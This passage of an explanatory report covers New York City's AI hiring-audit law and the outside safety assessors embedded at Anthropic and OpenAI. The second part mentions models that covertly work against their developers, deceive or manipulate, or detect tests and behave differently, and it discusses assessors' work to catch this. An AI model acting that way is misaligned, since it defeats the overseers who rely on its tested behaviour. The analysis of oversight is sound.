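| First employer | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Second employer | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
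| Both together | 400 of 1,000 | 388 of 1,000 | 0.97 |

The first employer can now publish a pooled ratio of 0.97, and its applicants cannot tell that women did much worse at that company. Pooling can also make a fair employer look biased. If women apply more often to a company that rejects nearly everyone, the combined figures will show a disparity even if each company treats both sexes alike.

An employer without enough records may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of audit reports did so, including one in which the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit could hardly detect bias in the tool, because random scores don't reflect how it treats applicants.

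### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

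| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit for some 95 per cent of these employers, but this does not show that those employers broke the law. An employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit where the students did not look, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law did not apply.

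The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect those that hire warehouse or restaurant staff. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants. But the search was a fair test of whether applicants can find the information, and most could not expect to find it. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* in September 2023 that the Cybersecurity Law Report had found only five companies' results through its own search and tips from lawyers and auditors, although Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers a month earlier.

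Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. This may mean the tools are fair, but employers also have good reason to withhold bad results, which a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use against them. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. One case they cite settled for $365,000. The theoretical maximum fine is higher, but it doesn't deter employers if the city never imposes it.

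Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the earlier sample's 2.3 per cent was a share of ratios. An audit that covers every combination of sex and race can contain 23 ratios. If each independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one. The newer figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools got worse or that employers became more honest.

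### Why employers must audit software they did not build

Most employers rent these tools from vendors, which hold the data and maintain the models, but the law makes the employer responsible for the audit. The city can regulate employers within its borders, while most vendors are based elsewhere, and employment law has traditionally dealt with whoever makes the hiring decision. In the lawsuit against Workday, however, a federal judge has held that a vendor can be liable too.

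The auditor therefore has to get data from a company that the law does not require to provide it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor said that "our only adversarial or third party was the vendor" and described having to be aggressive to get the data. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers made data harder to get. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors must work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The rules do not entitle them to the deep access that some AI developers now give outside assessors.

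Employers also pay for these negotiations, which lengthen the audit. It is cheapest for the vendor to commission one audit and share it with its customers. If an audit cost $20,000 and 50 employers shared it, each would pay $400. But that audit would pool the employers' data, so it may reveal little about any one of them. An audit of a single employer is more informative but costs more, and a small employer may have too few applicants for one.

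Some clients were also unwilling to believe that their software could be biased. One auditor compared their reactions to "the stages of grief". Another had clients who concluded that bias was impossible because they did not record ethnicity or sex. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. The rules give so little guidance on choosing data that, according to one interviewee, a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

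The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on how to improve them. Some refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. American law bars a public company's financial auditors from selling it certain other services, but Local Law 144 has no similar rule. In some early audits, another department of the same employer did the work, although the city's rules forbid auditors to work for the employer they audit.

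Groves and colleagues invited 42 people, and not every auditor who had published an audit agreed to take part. Auditors would also profit from a broader law, so their complaint that it covers too few tools is partly self-interested. Their accounts of vendors withholding data are more convincing because several auditors described similar, specific difficulties.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's department enforced the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits under the law, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.

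RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. An employer may have a good explanation for a missing audit, but the gap suggests that the department was overlooking signs that other officials could see.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. N'dure reports problems with 75 per cent of test calls to 311, the city's information line, about these tools. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The department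 relied on complaints to find breaches, but applicants in these cases are often unaware of the software and so have no reason to complain.

The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. During 2026 the department received more money and staff and set up a division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In a speech before a City Council hearing in October, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

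These changes give the department more capacity to enforce the law, but fines would be better evidence that it is doing so. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

### What better enforcement could not fix

If the department caught every breach, some employers would have to publish audits they had been hiding, and others would have to commission their first. But an employer could still avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives the software. The law applies if a tool's score counts for 40 per cent of a decision and two other criteria count for 30 per cent each. It does not apply if the score and a recruiter's opinion count for half each, because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. The software may be identical in both cases, and a recruiter who has seen the score may be influenced by it anyway.

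Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that civil society groups had warned of this gap. These groups often wanted to remove the words "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words and prevailed. There is a case for some limit, since without one an employer might need an audit for a score that nobody reads. But at present the employer decides whether it is exempt, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

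Even with better enforcement, the law would still require only one measure of bias, the impact ratio. That ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers or whether it disadvantages older or disabled applicants. An employer could also publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool.

The two kinds of failure make each other worse. The department cannot easily identify a breach when whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer privately gives a score. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but WilmerHale describes the commissioner as having general authority to issue subpoenas. If that authority covers hiring records, the department could ask employers that have published nothing how they use their software, and null compliance would hinder it much less than it hinders researchers.

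### What the law has achieved, and proposals to change it

Even so, the law has produced new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues' 116 audits came from 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and covering tools from 22 vendors. Anyone can now see, for example, how often demographic data is missing, something vendors had little reason to reveal. But researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports because the city has no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

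The law also created work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that clients who came for an audit later paid for broader help with responsible AI. One interviewee called the law "the first pancake", which is always bad but has to come before the others. But audits are only useful if auditors are willing to report bad results. One auditor stated whether tools had passed various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

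It is not known whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such hiring software for jobs in New York City. That removes any bias the software introduced, but the recruiters who replaced it may be more biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

Most of the detailed proposals for changing the law come from researchers. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, a shared collection of audits in a standard format, and published figures for selection by people as well as by software. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before using a tool. They would also require auditors to cover more groups, calculate the effect of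 missing data, and report results at the cutoffs employers actually use.

A minimum ratio would address the law's most obvious weakness, but on its own it would give employers another reason to hide bad audits. It would also need a rule for small groups, or one applicant's result could determine whether a tool was legal. Some employers might publish more if the law protected them from lawsuits over their own audits, but this could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. Registration avoids this trade-off. Combined with the broader definition, it would let the department treat the use of an unregistered tool as a breach without first establishing how much weight the employer gave the score.

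The city has so far ordered more research and a public report on how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026). Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

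## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, voluntarily let outside assessors work inside their companies, whereas auditors under New York's law may have to press a vendor for a spreadsheet of applicants. The assessors look for dangers that an impact ratio would not reveal, such as a model that covertly works against its developer's intentions.

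In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay at length.

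### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

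METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR had less freedom earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, still have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

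Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An assessor can read this material and tell the public what it implies. The public then has to trust the assessor, but no longer has to rely only on the company.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

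| Assessor | What it examines | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); later, its monitoring | Two assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
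| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for the task. This can include source code, training data, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining. If a clue led it to a different run, it would presumably have to ask OpenAI to widen the assessment.

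*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

Apollo faces a tighter restriction on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that her team dropped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but when a decision leaves no written record, the company being assessed decides whether the public hears about it.

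OpenAI can also ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company published in September include time to fix a problem before an assessor reveals it. Security researchers commonly give companies such time because attackers can exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay matters more when a launch is close. If an assessor told the company about a serious flaw on 1 March and agreed to wait 30 days, and the company released the model on 10 March, customers would use it for three weeks before they could read the finding.

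Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible. He has more doubts about Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's main readers are the people whose work it examines, so its role may well make the models safer without making OpenAI answer to anyone outside the company.

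### Why assessors want more than queries

Until recently, most outside testers could only question a nearly finished model and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a thorough audit also requires white-box access, which lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. An auditor with the weights can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, and can check whether a little extra training brings back a dangerous ability that the developer had suppressed. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

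Some arithmetic shows how little a clean black-box test can prove. Suppose an assessor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Even this conclusion assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way during testing as it does in normal use. The second assumption is doubtful because models can increasingly detect tests.

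Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and how dangerous it is in that time depends partly on the company's procedures. Apollo sells embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, but the example supports that conclusion.

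More access also brings more risk, because an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors work on a company's premises so that the weights never leave, and both developers now allow this.

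### What each level of access can prove

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits. He and more than 30 others proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Level 1 is an audit of a system over a limited period, which according to The Decoder is roughly what developers already allowed at the time. At level 4, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. This level would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as the next goal for those furthest ahead.

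The scale covers a company's decisions and security as well as its models. The conclusions an auditor can reach depend largely on what she can see and for how long.

| What the auditor has | What she can conclude | What she cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to her own questions | That a fault exists; roughly how common it is in conditions like the test | That faults she did not test for are absent; what causes them |
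| The weights and internal calculations | Whether the model has hidden abilities that standard methods can bring out; sometimes why it fails | Whether staff follow the company's safety procedures |
| Records, earlier checkpoints and interviews with staff | Whether the company's account matches its records | Whether the records are complete |
| Continuous access, with checks against deception | Whether the safeguards keep working, and whether large-scale concealment is unlikely | Whether next year's model will be safe |

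Neither Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI nor METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes near level 4. Transluce will see some of what is in the third row, for one set of tests. METR has something closer to continuous access, but it relies on tools and records that Anthropic controls.

Auditors need sound methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. An auditor who uses a different test each year cannot tell whether a company has improved.

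### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year before its staff began working inside the company, and had already publicly disagreed with one. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

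The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. Part of it assesses misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It argued, among other things, that its models were probably not very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

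Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the review before the new arrangement began, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

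METR's and Anthropic's different reasons matter more than their agreement. If the models were safe because the safeguards worked, the same safeguards might keep the next model safe, but if they were safe because they were weak, the conclusion might no longer hold after the next improvement. The review also appeared about three months after the date it covered, when developers were already releasing newer models.

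Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but the public report made its monitoring look better than the full report did, and outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version. This is good evidence that access to private documents can change an auditor's conclusions, even if the auditor doesn't work in the company's offices.

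METR had much more to work with for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers speed up theirs. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

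Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing does not show whether METR's review affected the decision.

### Who chooses the assessor and who can act

Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

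METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge of bias, since an assessor beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to call a report far from adequate. But in both autumn reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The reviews show that METR will criticise the company's reasoning, but not what either side would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

Who can choose or dismiss an auditor matters more to the auditor's independence than who pays, though people often judge by payment. Payment does matter, as financial audit shows. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The scandal helped bring about the American limits on auditors' other services, and a board that inspects auditors. But companies still pay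 their own auditors, and the largest American banks pay fees that help fund their examiners.

| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Examination of a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Independent directors | A government agency | Anthropic |
| Can the company end the examination? | It can change auditors but must still have an audit | No | Yes |
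| Who sees the findings | The public sees the auditor's opinion | Usually only the bank and the agency | The public, after redactions |
| Who can act on a bad finding | Investors, directors and regulators | The agency, by fining the bank or ordering changes | Mainly Anthropic |

METR is fairly secure financially, having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it depends on Anthropic for access, which money can't replace, and without it METR would have to go back to testing released models. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is more of a concern than its finances.

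Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore right about the assessors' access but not about their power. A bank examiner can require changes, and the bank cannot ask her to leave. METR can tell the public about a danger, which bank examiners rarely do, but it cannot make Anthropic delay a model. Supervisors' power does not guarantee action, however. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings.

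European regulators could give a bad finding more force. The EU's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). The AI Office would also know from a published METR warning which documents to demand, even if Anthropic had redacted the evidence.

### The White House accord

American companies have also promised their own government that they will work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The promise is one of the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

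The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. An early start is useful if they spend the time learning how a company operates, but it is a problem if the company agrees on a narrow assignment in December and then treats it as meeting whatever standard follows. Financial auditors know which accounting rules to apply before they start, while these auditors may at first have only the company's own policies to check against.

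The wording "auditors or evaluators" could also cover very different kinds of work. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, though he thinks the agreements break Altman's earlier promise. The public would learn very different things from a six-week study of one set of tests than from a continuing examination of the whole company. The January standards could address this by specifying what an auditor must see, how long a company may delay a report, and who must respond to a serious finding. The accord is voluntary, so a company could still decline to follow the standards.
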